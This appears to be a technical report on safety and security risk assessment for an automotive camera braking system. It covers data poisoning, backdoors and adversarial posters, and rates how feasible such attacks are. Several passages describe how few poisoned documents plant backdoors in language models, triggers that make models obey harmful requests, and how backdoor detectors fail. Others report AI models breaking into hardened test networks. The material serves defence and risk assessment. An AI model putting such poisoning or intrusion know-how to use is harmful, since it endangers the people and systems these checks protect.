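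The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

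Backdoors that trigger behaviour more complex than gibberish may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also did not test image networks, so their figure of 250 is not an estimate for the camera.

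The finding still matters for risk ratings, because many analysts express poisoning as a percentage of the training data. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An analyst who tested only the smallest model and took 0.0035% as the requirement would conclude that an attack on the largest needs about 5,400 documents, nearly 22 times too many. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

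The same mistake could make the carmaker's checks too weak. In an invented example, 250 wrong labels create a backdoor in a trial with 100,000 images, and the real training set has 10 million.

| | If the attack needs the same share (0.25%) | If it needs the same count (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels needed | 25,000 | 250 |
| Time for one worker at 1,000 images a day | 25 days | A quarter of a day |
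| Chance that checking 1,000 random labels finds a wrong one | 92% | 2.5% |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned labels, the team would have to check about 120,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 250. Until someone has measured this for the camera network, it is safer to assume that the number needed is fixed, whatever the size of the dataset.

Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. Eric Oermann and colleagues published a study of this in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, where Oermann works, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and common benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*,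 a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Because 0.001% is a share, a hospital can't tell from it how many false articles would be enough to corrupt a larger dataset.

Oermann's team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Such a filter needs an independent source of facts. In the braking example, the closest equivalent is the radar, provided that nobody has poisoned its data too.

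### Points of entry and their checks

An attacker can poison data as early as its collection. The carmaker gathers footage from test cars and customers' cars, and someone could stage scenes for them to record. The available check is a signed record of which car made each clip, where and when, and a limit on how many clips one car or place can contribute. The limit should be a fixed number of clips, since a percentage would let the attacker contribute more as the dataset grew. Text from the web is harder to control. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes expert screening as impractical because the datasets are so large.

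A single worker who labels images can directly influence what the network learns. Assigning images at random stops a worker from choosing which ones to mislabel. Checking a random sample of labels finds little if only a few hundred are wrong, so it is better to look where errors are likely. For example, the team can train a network on one contractor's labels, run it on another contractor's images, and recheck every image where the network's output differs from the label. This should reveal people whom the second contractor labelled as empty road. The comparison won't work if both contractors made the same false labels, or if the attacker altered images but left the labels correct.

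A pretrained model may already contain a fault when the carmaker downloads it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. The carmaker can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. A match shows that nobody swapped the file on the way, but the publisher's own copy may be poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for malicious code packed with a model, but finding behaviour hidden in the weights requires a backdoor detector.

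Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as Souly and colleagues point out. The team should keep a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and run both versions on the same images. If training meant to improve detection at night makes the network worse at detecting people at bus stops, someone should examine the new data. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor if its trigger is missing from those images.

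When a system is trained on feedback from its use, members of the public can influence the training data. Suppose cars upload a clip whenever a driver cancels automatic braking, and the system labels the clip as a false alarm. A group of owners could deliberately cancel braking for a certain kind of pedestrian until the network learned to ignore them. To guard against this, developers can keep such clips out of training until someone who doesn't know what the driver did has labelled them.

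An attacker's last opportunity is to replace an updated network between its final test and its release. To prevent this, the team can record the hash of the file that passed the tests and refuse to sign any other. The cars then receive the network that the team tested, but it may still contain a backdoor that the tests missed.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started a programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network. It is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the hidden behaviour. It needs more computing but was arguably the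 more successful method, especially as models grew.

One of the report's results, from a competition on an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors, is particularly relevant to the camera network. Small added pictures, such as a smiley face, caused the wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, and natural objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, did so 18% to 43% of the time. A tool called FEUD reconstructed the triggers as images, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. The clownfish was identified by 92% of them, but the wood-grain texture by only 5%, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A carmaker could therefore reconstruct a trigger and still not know what to look for on the road.

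Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. Four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. An attacker who wants to cause H2 may not need a reliable backdoor, because if a sticker affects 30% of passing cars and 1,000 pass in a day, 300 brake hard.

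Detectors also raise false alarms, partly because clean networks can learn shortcuts that act like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that associates cows with grass. A security team would dismiss such an alarm once it knew nobody had planted the shortcut. A safety team should still investigate, because a shortcut that makes the network miss pedestrians leads to H1 whether or not someone planted it. Scanning is therefore more useful in a joint analysis than in a security analysis alone.

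Microsoft's scanner for language models relies on their tendency to memorise training data. It gets a model to repeat fragments of the data used to poison it and scores them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false positives. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images.

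A model may also memorise too little for this to work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be close to a trigger. For one planted backdoor, trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but for another they scored only 7 above. The test somewhat favours the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would depend on the test prompts happening to include something similar.

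The broadest test is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which built about 800 backdoored language models. The defender has the model and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a prompt never found the planted one. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one identified it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding one. With 24,000 tokens to choose from, there are nearly 14 trillion possible three-token triggers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

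Part of the difficulty may be that a backdoor isn't a separate piece of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a trigger changes the output language. It compares the ten attention heads (components that relate words to one another) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. If other backdoors also reuse working components, removing one from a deployed model could damage its normal behaviour. Searching for triggers can't detect poisoning that doesn't use one, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out.

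A clean scan is therefore modest evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a scanner finds 80% of them. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor falls to about one in 5,000. That is a fivefold reduction, but nobody knows the backdoor rate or the scanner's detection rate for camera networks.

### Writing poisoning into the hazard log

A hazard log is a running record of hazards, their causes and the measures against them. The team should give each point of entry its own line, because different people are responsible for checking each one. In the braking example, the line for labelling might have H1 as the hazard and false labels from a contractor's worker as the cause. It should also list the network versions trained on those labels, any other network that used them, and how many labels one person can change. The team should not invent a failure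 rate for poisoning or add one to the radar's hardware failure rate.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Process measures, such as assigning images at random and requiring two people to approve a release | One person can't easily choose what to mislabel or swap the finished network | People who cooperate, and data that was poisoned before it arrived |
| Provenance records | The team can trace bad data to its source and find every version trained on it | Staged scenes and false labels from an approved source |
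| Independent test data | The team can discover errors that training labels and the contractor's own test labels have in common | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test |
| Diverse suppliers | One compromised supplier can't poison the networks for both sensors | Suppliers that share a subcontractor, a public dataset or a pretrained model |

Using diverse suppliers reduces the risk of H1 but can increase the risk of H2. Suppose each sensor has its own network, and each labelling contractor has a 1% chance of employing someone who plants a backdoor in every network the contractor labels for. If one contractor labels the data for both networks, there is a 1% chance that both are poisoned. With an unrelated contractor for each network, that chance falls to 0.01%, which reduces the risk of H1. But one poisoned network is enough to cause H2, and the chance of having at least one rises from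 1% to almost 2%. If the carmaker hires a second contractor, the log should also include a measure against H2, such as the gentle braking proposed earlier for patterned posters.

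## Rating how feasible an attack is

The hazard log has no failure rate for poisoned labels, and nobody can supply one for printed patterns either. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, note the lack of empirical data on the motives, costs and benefits of attacking traffic signs.

The feasibility rating in a TARA depends on how much effort an attack would take, which analysts can study even if nobody has tried it. The rating is only a rough guide to frequency, because some easy attacks are rare. Almost anyone could drop a brick from a motorway bridge, for example, but few people do. Still, a rating based on effort is likely to stay accurate for longer than one based on motive, because motives can change quickly while a car's design stays much the same for years.

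### Scoring the attacker's effort

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three examples of rating methods, though the standard does not prescribe one. The most detailed, based on attack potential, scores five factors and adds them up. Breier and Hou list the values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
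| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A higher total means a harder attack. Feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. The team then combines the feasibility rating with the impact. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 5 for high feasibility, 4 for medium, 3 for low, and 2 for very low.

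An attack with several steps needs one score for the whole path. In an example from *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), one step takes an expert 14 days with public information, and another takes an expert 7 days with restricted information. Each step scores 10. Together they take 21 days and require the restricted information, so the path scores 13, which is just within the range for high feasibility.

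The two simpler methods in Annex G require less judgement. The attack-vector method considers only how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a wide network gets a high rating, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The other method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software weaknesses:

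*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

The four variables represent the attack vector, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. An *E* of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Breier and Hou show that *E* cannot exceed 0.91 for a physical attack, so both methods always rate physical attacks very low. Reading a key through an open debug port, which anyone can do, therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a secure chip.

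These methods are quick to use for attacks over a network, such as one on the update server. They don't suit a deceptive poster beside the road, because the attacker neither touches the car nor connects to it. If the team classified the poster as a physical attack, its risk value could not exceed 2.

### Scoring a deceptive poster

Suppose someone wants to cause H2 with a poster that the camera network mistakes for a pedestrian. In the first version of the attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and confidential details of how the car processes images. In the other versions, the attacker designs posters on publicly available networks and tries them on a car of the same type. All the scores are invented.

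| Factor | With inside knowledge, within a month | Without it, within a month | Without it, in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17, medium | 10, high | 23, low |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If the attack takes the same time without inside knowledge, its feasibility rises from medium to high. But if it takes four months without that knowledge, its feasibility falls to low, because the extra time adds 13 points and doing without inside knowledge removes only 7. The team can check this by giving testers a month to design a working poster without access to the network.

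Causing H1 by deceiving both sensors is harder. If the attack also requires a radar specialist and specialised equipment, the second version's score rises from 10 to 16, which means medium feasibility.

The score falls to 0, as the SAHARA ratings for the patterned jacket do, once anyone can get a finished copy, for example by printing a poster that someone has put online. Breier and Hou recommend rating a follower who copies a known attack, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade. For the electromagnetic pulse attack described earlier, they give the first attacker a score of 27, which means very low feasibility. A follower scores 11 as the car's owner, 15 in a workshop and 21 as a stranger, so the same attack can get any of the four feasibility ratings.

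### Evidence from two attacks

Hamon and Junklewitz, in a 2023 study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, give good evidence that a published attack can take more effort than it seems. They reproduced GRAPHITE, which designs patches to make a network misread traffic signs. Its inventors reported that the patches still worked in 77.5% of simulated changes to the image, such as a different viewpoint. Hamon and Junklewitz got 75.4% with the same kinds of change but only 55% with a different set. The rate was between 7% and 18% when they combined rotation and a colour shift of the patch with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective.

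They also stuck printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but a small change in camera angle could make it fail. They spent much of their effort on software, because the original paper left out settings and the published code had faults. Although they had expertise in both AI and security, they could not reliably produce robust printed patches in the time available. They concluded that an attack on real roads would take significant resources and knowledge.

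This supports scoring several points for time and expertise, at least for this attack with the tools of 2023. It is weaker evidence that a determined attacker would fail. In one set of simulations, the patches worked 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Some combinations of sign and false reading were therefore much more vulnerable than others, and an attacker can choose the most vulnerable one. Hamon and Junklewitz also mention that altering a sign at random might have a similar effect. The team should rate this cruder attack as a separate path, because the easiest path determines the rating.

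ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, provide evidence that an attack can be easier than it seems. They simulated false sensor data on the internal network of a car with a lane-keeping system. One attacker had confidential design data and the other had none. The attacks had practically the same effect. Both moved the car 1.25 metres from its intended path, when 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane, and kept it outside the lane for about 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. No monitor flagged more than 2.4% of the data samples during either attack, compared with 1% in normal driving.

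The attack that used design data scored 21, which is low feasibility, and the one that didn't scored 8, which is high. For a severe impact, the risk value was 3 for the first attack and 5 for the second. Knowledge of the item accounted for 7 of the 13 points between the scores. The other 6 came from ud din and Ahmed's judgement that the second attack also needed less time and expertise. Without that judgement, the second attack would have scored 14, which is medium feasibility.

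The simulation covered one lane change by a 380 kg vehicle at 20 km/h. The attacker could already alter messages on the car's network, which did not authenticate them, so the result may not apply to a car whose network does. It also doesn't show how easily someone could deceive a camera. Still, the result is a good reason not to give an attack points for secrecy just because its first known version relied on confidential data.

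### What the score leaves out

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) studied how to measure attacks on machine learning models in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort and that analysts have to interpret four values separately. The points scale reduces effort to one total and also omits information that matters for the camera.

The first omission is the success rate, so a poster that deceives one passing car in 100 gets the same score as one that deceives them all. On a busy road, the weaker poster would still cause H2 regularly, and so would an unreliable backdoor. But the weaker poster is much less useful against a particular person who drives past once a day, because the attacker would have to wait 100 days on average. The team can include this wait in elapsed time for a targeted attack, but should record the success rate separately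 whether or not the attack is targeted.

Transfer, meaning whether a pattern designed on one network also works on another, affects the score only indirectly. An attacker needs only public knowledge if patterns transfer well, but may need the car's own network if they don't. Hamon and Junklewitz think transfer is likely, but the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars mostly failed. The carmaker can find out how well patterns transfer to its own camera by designing them on several public networks and counting how many work on it.

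The scale has no factor for detectability either. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that evaluations of such attacks usually ignore the chance of detection, and proposes a statistical estimate of damage for comparing models. In the lane-keeping study, the attack that the monitors missed and four cruder attacks that they detected all got a risk value of 5. ud din and Ahmed suggest multiplying by an evasion factor *E*, the share of samples that the best monitor does not flag. For a severe impact and high feasibility, the formula is:

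risk = 1 + 4*E*

The stealthy attack then scores 4.91, while an attack that freezes one sensor reading scores 2.35.

This adjustment usefully separates the two attacks, but a carmaker should apply it cautiously. An alarm doesn't stop a car by itself, and in the simulation the frozen reading sent the car 64 metres off course. The team should reduce the risk value only if tests show that the car can detect the attack and reach a safe state in time. Counting the share of samples flagged can also make a monitor look weaker than it is. A monitor that checks the data 1,000 times a second and flags two thirds of the samples will probably raise the alarm almost immediately.

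Finally, the score doesn't measure how many cars one successful attack could affect. Hamon and Junklewitz estimate that an attack on a whole fleet could increase the impact by orders of magnitude. EVITA, an older car security method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives a higher severity rating to injuries involving several vehicles. For the poster, the team can record how many cars run the same version of the camera network.

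### Attackers who use AI

A capable AI model can reduce both the expertise and the time an attack requires. Zero Energy is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulation of a well-protected company network, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April of that year, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI.

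Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The car in the braking example has no network like the one in the cyber range, but the carmaker might keep its training labels on one. Suppose the team had assumed that breaking into that network would take several experts up to six months, which gives a score of 25 and a feasibility rating of very low. If one proficient person could do it in a day with an AI model, the score would drop to 3 and the rating would rise to high.

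The test conditions don't justify such a large change for every company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, and the models only had to get one administrator's credential. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

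Other tests show rapid progress, though with more failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware, which resemble a car's components more than an office network does. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. AI has also found weaknesses in connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

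Attacks by criminals have changed less. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". These statements can both be true, because criminals may not yet be able to use the strongest models without safeguards.

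Attackers may not have to wait long for capable models without safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the gap later narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. Even so, a carmaker whose cars will be on the road for over a decade shouldn't rely on the safeguards of today's public models to keep an attack's feasibility rating low.

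The points scale reflects some of this progress very unevenly. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took about 10 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours. Both times score 0 because they are under a day, whereas shortening an attack from five weeks to four removes 13 points. The team should therefore pay most attention to attacks it expects to take a little over a month.

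None of these tests involved deceptive posters. An AI model could probably have helped Hamon and Junklewitz repair the published code and find the missing settings. It would have been less help with printing the patches, placing them accurately and making them work from different angles. It is therefore reasonable to lower the expertise score for the poster attack first, and to lower the elapsed time score only if a trial with an AI assistant supports it.

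### When to rate an attack again

Breier and Hou would reopen a decision if the design or the attackers in scope change, if another secret key or security check turns out to need protection, or if someone publishes an attack on the same type of component. For a camera network in a period of fast AI progress, the team needs a longer list of reasons to reopen a decision.

| Event | What to review |
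|---|---|
| Someone publishes an attack on this network or a similar one | Time and expertise, for a follower |
| A copy of the network or its design data leaks | Knowledge of the item |
| Patterns designed on public networks deceive the car's camera | Knowledge of the item and the recorded transfer rate |
| A new AI model completes an attack step that previously needed an expert | Time and expertise |
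| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Time and expertise, without credit for safeguards |
| The manufacturer releases a new network or adds a connection to the car | The whole score |
| Someone finds a way past a monitor | Detectability |

Reviewing the ratings every six months would also make sense, because small improvements in AI tools can add up without any one of them prompting a new rating. In about eight months, AISI's results went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to success in every completed run on a hardened one.

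### When raters disagree

Two careful analysts can put the same attack in different bands. If both assume no inside knowledge, but one expects the poster to take four weeks and the other expects five, their totals are 10 and 23. The extra week adds 13 points, more than the 11-point difference between public and strictly confidential knowledge.

Breier and Hou cite criticism from industry that the points method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. Published scales differ too. Breier and Hou give 4 points when a workshop has the car for hours or days, while EVITA gives 4 points to an attack that needs up to a month of access and up to 100 targets. EVITA also gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, so the four-month poster would score 16 instead of 23 and move up a band.

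Teams have few published ratings to check their own against. Pavlitska and colleagues mention an earlier TARA of vehicle perception that included attacks on traffic signs, and a study of AI security risks in driving systems that did not include a complete TARA.

Software can reduce some of the variation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, attribute inconsistent results to analysts' biases, assumptions and incomplete attention to detail. Their system, DefenseWeaver, uses language models to build attack trees and rate the risks. In four car projects it found 11 attack paths that testers then confirmed. This is good evidence that it can find real attacks, but not that its feasibility ratings are accurate. A program can also repeat the same mistake in every rating, so consistent results may still be wrong.

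A carmaker can reduce disagreement more simply by writing an example from its own cars beside every level of the scale. The example for "unlimited" access could be putting up a poster beside a public road. Two or three people should then score the attack separately and compare their scores for each factor before they look at the totals. If they disagree about elapsed time, they will learn more from a month-long trial than from further discussion.

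Until the team has such evidence, it can adapt a rule Breier and Hou propose for hardware and give no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated. The poster would then get 10 points and a high feasibility rating. If testers with the right skills and tools spend a month without finding a pattern that works, the team can justify a lower rating, and should record what the testers tried and which AI models they used.

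## Resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements

An attack rated highly feasible calls for a protective measure, but some of these measures make accidents more likely. In the braking example, requiring radar confirmation before hard braking would defeat a deceptive poster but could delay braking for a real pedestrian. Most published methods for joint analysis don't explain how to settle such conflicts, so the team needs its own procedure.

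### Four relations between requirements

Kolb and colleagues adopt four relations between safety and security from earlier work and illustrate conflict with a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door, which stops hijackers but could also stop someone from reaching a pilot who has collapsed.

| Relation | Meaning | In the braking example |
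|---|---|---|
| Support | Meeting one requirement helps to meet the other | Having different people label the test footage reveals both honest mistakes and poisoned labels |
| Conflict | Meeting one makes the other harder to meet | Discarding messages that fail authentication blocks forged detections but also loses genuine ones that noise has garbled |
| Dependence | One holds only if the other does | The car brakes reliably only if nobody can install altered brake software |
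| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting old footage at the manufacturer doesn't change how the car brakes |

The same measure can relate differently to different hazards. Radar confirmation helps against H2, whether the cause is a poster or an odd shadow, but conflicts with preventing H1. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) also reports a case study in which the same events interacted in very different ways. The team should therefore record the relation separately for each hazard.

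Ordinary fault trees and attack trees can't show a conflict because they can't express that an event causes one problem and its absence causes another. Kolb and colleagues suggest adding a NOT gate, so that a tree can show that an unlocked door leads to a burglary and a locked door leads to people being trapped. Only five of the 14 methods they surveyed can express all four relations between safety and security.

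### Robust training and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data to teach the network to resist them, but this usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help to classify ordinary images but that small changes can disrupt. A fine texture typical of clothing might be one such feature, and a network that ignores it is harder to deceive but has less information for recognising clothing.

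*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained, or robust, image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bunzel could match every design exactly, and the average loss was 8.5 points. A few robust models outperformed their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from publications rather than retesting them, and the newest robust model dates from 2024. The attacks in these tests also change every pixel slightly, so training against printed patterns may affect accuracy by a different amount.

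*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors for driving, which are closer to the camera network. Training one detector against patches on stop signs reduced the share of objects it found in ordinary photographs from 51.5% to 50.3%, and cut the success rate of one attack on stop signs from 70% of images to 15%. The success rate of one attack on cars also fell, from 91% to 61%, but that of square patches on people rose from 59% to 65%.

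Measuring a loss in percentage points can be misleading for a network that makes few mistakes. This detector already missed nearly half of the objects, so the loss of 1.2 points increased its misses by only about 2.5%. In the braking example, a loss of 0.2 points would triple the camera's misses, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

Newer methods make models robust to attack with less loss of ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes one for models that recognise a location from a photograph. Two models trained this way identified 47% and 55% of locations under attack, while losing less than five points of accuracy on ordinary images. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56% and 58%, but it lost roughly three times as much ordinary accuracy, and no version of it stayed within the five-point limit. A carmaker could likewise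 set a limit on misses in ordinary conditions and choose the most robust network within it.

Another option is to treat ordinary and attacked images differently. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes RobustDet, a detector with separate weights for each. It outperforms adversarial training on both types of image, although it scores at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

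### Other conflicts typical of learned components

An input filter removes suspicious parts of an image before the network processes it. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that smooths areas of sharp contrast. It reduced the success of the stop sign attack from 70% to 49%, but the detector then found only 43.6% of ordinary objects, a much larger loss than with adversarial training. A patch with a smooth texture worked slightly better with the filter than without it. Another filter, which detects patches and removes them, caused almost no loss of ordinary detections and reduced the success of square patches on people from 59% to 12%, but it had no effect on the stop sign attack.

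A filter could instead reject whole images that seem to show an attack. *AD²* (2026) found that images from one blurring attack stood out from clean images, but images from other attacks overlapped with clean ones. A filter strict enough to catch those other attacks would also reject many clean images, which in the braking example would make H1 more likely.

A safe stop protects against accidents but also gives an attacker a way to stop the car. If the car slows down whenever its radar is covered, an attacker needs only a piece of tape. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Graph* that a safety response can also help an attacker get further into a system. They simulated a chemical plant in which a fault can lead staff to turn on a maintenance mode or a diagnostic connection. When they modelled only attacks and faults, they found no path to the critical failure. After they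 added the safety procedures, planning software found one, and they confirmed each step on a test system. A car that stops and then opens a remote diagnostic link might have a similar weakness. The car would be safer if it opened no new connections during a stop and let the driver move away from danger.

Assessors need details of the network and its failures, but the same details can help an attacker. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, describe the same difficulty after an incident, when safety culture encourages sharing information that could help other attackers. One way to reduce this conflict is to make security depend on a small secret. Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, uses random numbers to generate slightly different detectors for each video frame. Attackers who knew the design but not the random numbers succeeded in at most 25.7% of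 images, compared with 19.5% for attackers who knew only the original detector. A carmaker could therefore show assessors the whole design without weakening security much.

Logging helps the team find out why a car failed to detect a pedestrian and whether someone caused the failure, but it could lead to L4 because the footage shows strangers. The car could save only the few seconds before a driver brakes harder than the system did, encrypt them, and delete them after 30 days. The team would then have no record of near misses that the driver didn't notice.

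Human confirmation works only if people read the requests. Suppose a reviewer can carefully check 50 changes to training labels a day and recognises 90% of the harmful ones. If 500 requests arrive in a day and the reviewer checks 50 at random, the chance of catching a given harmful change falls to 9%. An attacker could cause this by submitting hundreds of harmless changes. Limiting the number of changes each contractor can submit would help, as would asking for confirmation only when a change could affect H1 or H2.

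### A procedure for settling a conflict

The team should first state both requirements in terms of the losses they are meant to prevent. "Discard every message that fails authentication" is a solution, and its purpose is to stop forged detections from causing injuries in this car or a following one (L2). The opposing requirement is meant to stop lost detections from causing injury to a pedestrian (L1). Neither purpose requires the car to discard every message that fails authentication.

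The next step is to look for a design that removes the conflict. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) uses separate permissions for keeping a device's data visible, letting that data influence automatic decisions, and letting the device give commands. In the braking example, a radar detection that failed authentication could make the car warn the driver and slow down gently, but not brake hard. An error-correcting code could also repair many messages garbled by noise.

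If the conflict remains, the team compares how often each option would lead to each loss and identifies which assumptions would reverse the result. Menon and Vidalis suggest favouring one side and adding a layer of protection for the other. This is sensible, but they did not test it on a case, and the extra layer may cause a new conflict.

Finally, a manager responsible for the whole car should hear both teams, decide, and sign a record of the remaining risk. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* points out that managing both fields involves power relations between professionals as well as trade-offs. If the network team decided alone, it might choose whatever was easiest to train. The record should state how the decision affects pedestrians, because they have no say in it.

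### Working the comparison for robust training

Suppose robust training raises the camera's ordinary misses from 0.1% to 0.3% and cuts the success of attacks on it from 30% to 10%. These figures are invented. If a share *a* of encounters is attacked, the camera's total miss rates are:

- ordinary training: 0.001 × (1 − *a*) + 0.3 × *a*
- robust training: 0.003 × (1 − *a*) + 0.1 × *a*

Total misses with and without robust training are equal when *a* = 0.002 / 0.202, or about 1%. Robust training therefore reduces the camera's total misses only if attackers target more than about one encounter in 100. At the example's rate of one in 10,000, robust training raises total misses from 1,030 to 3,010 per million encounters.

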